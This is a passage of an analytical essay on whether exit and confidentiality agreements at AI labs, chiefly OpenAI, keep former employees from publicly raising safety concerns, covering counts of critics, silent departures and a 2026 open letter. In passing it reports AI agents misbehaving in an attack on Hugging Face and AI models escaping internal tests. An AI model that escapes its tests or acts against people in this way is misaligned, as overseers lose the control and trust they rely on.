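Counts of public critics don't show whether criticism of OpenAI became more common after the release, because the result depends heavily on the starting date. Among Kokotajlo and the people in the table, two former OpenAI employees criticized the company publicly between January 2024 and the release, or about 0.4 a month. Ten did so in the 30 months after it, or about 0.3 a month, which suggests that criticism became slightly rarer. The ten include Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, but not Cunningham, who wrote only to colleagues. If the count starts in January 2023 instead, the earlier rate falls to about 0.12 a month, and the rate more than doubled after the release.

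Saunders and Aschenbrenner described specific security problems in 2024, soon after OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement clauses. Later critics mostly offered judgments. We would expect roughly this pattern if OpenAI had lifted its ban on criticism but kept its confidentiality clause, though a dozen cases are too few to establish that this is the reason.

The number of critics could have grown even if exit terms had stayed the same. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and about 4,500 in 2026. If the same share of staff resigned and spoke out each year, there would now be nearly six times as many critics a year. The press and public also pay more attention to AI, so a farewell post that few people would have noticed in 2022 can become national news.

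Critics in 2026 also had more to criticize. Coxon and Robinson were both reacting to the attack on Hugging Face, and nothing comparable had happened when Leike resigned. Since January 2026, SB 53 has also protected some reports by researchers in California.

Many lab employees have become much richer, which could increase or reduce disclosure depending on whether they have been able to sell their shares. Those who have sold take less financial risk by speaking, while someone whose unsold shares have risen tenfold has more to lose.

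The labs' plans to go public may also affect whether former employees speak out. Nolan reported in September that Anthropic had filed for a listing that could value it at nearly $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was preparing its own. After a listing, the company has less control over who can sell shares, so some people who had stayed quiet may speak. A company that goes public must also describe its risks to investors, and a former employee who knows the description is false can report it to the SEC.

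### The people who are missing

A table like this one includes only people who spoke publicly, so it can't show what share of departing employees stay silent. If five former employees publicly criticized each of two labs, the labs would look the same in the table, even if ten people had left the first and 500 had left the second. Half of those who left the first lab would have spoken out, compared with 1% of those who left the second.

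Fortune (2024) named eight researchers whose exits, according to Kokotajlo, had reduced the number of OpenAI staff working on the safety of human-level AI. One of them, the co-founder John Schulman, wrote when he left for Anthropic that a lack of support for safety research was not the reason. Two others, Jeffrey Wu and Todor Markov, signed the April 2025 court brief about OpenAI's nonprofit, so a list of silent former employees made in August 2024 would have been out of date eight months later if it included them.

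When OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever left in May 2024, he wrote that he was confident the company would build safe AI. He had already sent board members a 52-page memo in 2023 that accused Sam Altman of a pattern of lying. His concerns became public only after a legal order required him to testify in Elon Musk's lawsuit, where he described the memo under oath in October 2025.

Other senior people left without saying much about safety in public. Gizmodo joked about how often OpenAI's heads of safety leave. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* reports that Chloé Bakalar, reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist, left within a year of joining. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems team, had announced his departure in July 2026. Their exits made news mainly because of the jobs they had held. They may have had no complaint, or one they couldn't or didn't want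 to share.

Former employees who say nothing in public may still have raised concerns privately. The table would not include someone who calls a regulator in confidence or persuades a former manager to run a missing test, though these may be some of the most useful disclosures.

A better study would start from a complete list of safety staff, such as everyone credited on a lab's published safety research. Researchers could then check every year who had left, what each person had signed and whether they had spoken publicly. Most of this is feasible, but finding out what people signed would be hard because some agreements are secret.

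### How much do exit terms explain?

Several of these cases are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the case against silence clauses, which would hold that exit terms decide what outsiders learn. Leike spoke while OpenAI could still threaten former employees' equity. He presumably had a lot of money at stake, though he soon had a senior job at Anthropic and so did not depend on OpenAI's goodwill for his career. Aschenbrenner told Patel that he had passed up close to $1 million in equity by not signing.

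We can learn little from such cases about people with milder concerns, because we would expect the most determined critics to speak publicly whether the clauses suppressed a few warnings or hundreds.

People who seemed free to criticize often disclosed little, which is harder to reconcile with the strong claim. Brundage, Sharma, Coxon and Robinson all publicly attacked the industry or voiced worries about it, but none described a failed test that outsiders had not heard about. Confidentiality clauses explain some of this. But Coxon said he had seen no compromise on safety at Anthropic, so he may have had no incident to report. Many safety researchers also care more about where the technology is heading than about any single broken rule, and they can explain that worry without revealing secrets.

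What outsiders learn about safety also depends on things other than how labs treat departing employees. The best evidence is that Hubinger and Marks spoke while still employed, when they had more to lose than former employees do. An angry employer can fire current employees as well as threaten their shares.

In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,300 employees of AI labs signed an open letter. Nolan reports that the signatories, who included senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, asked for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. The organizers called this proposal "pacing", a word Wang had coined. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* covered the letter alongside the escapes of AI models from internal tests.

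According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI. That is about 9% of its staff. Two years earlier, only four current OpenAI employees had signed the *Right to Warn* letter, all anonymously.

Exit terms can't explain most of this change, because the people who signed in July had not left. A lab can't easily punish 394 employees it needs. They were also asking for something their leaders were coming to support. By October, Anthropic's chief executive had called for the industry to slow down and Altman had backed the idea. Signing such a letter takes less courage than accusing your own manager of skipping a test, and the signatories did not have to reveal anything about their labs.

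The most detailed account of a safety failure in this period also came from people who had not left a lab to write it. METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's internal records of the Hugging Face attack and published a report in August 2026 describing the attack's scale and how the agents had misbehaved. They could do this because OpenAI gave them access and an employee, Korbak, answered their technical questions. If OpenAI's staff now hesitate to talk to outside investigators, the public could lose more information than it would through any exit agreement.
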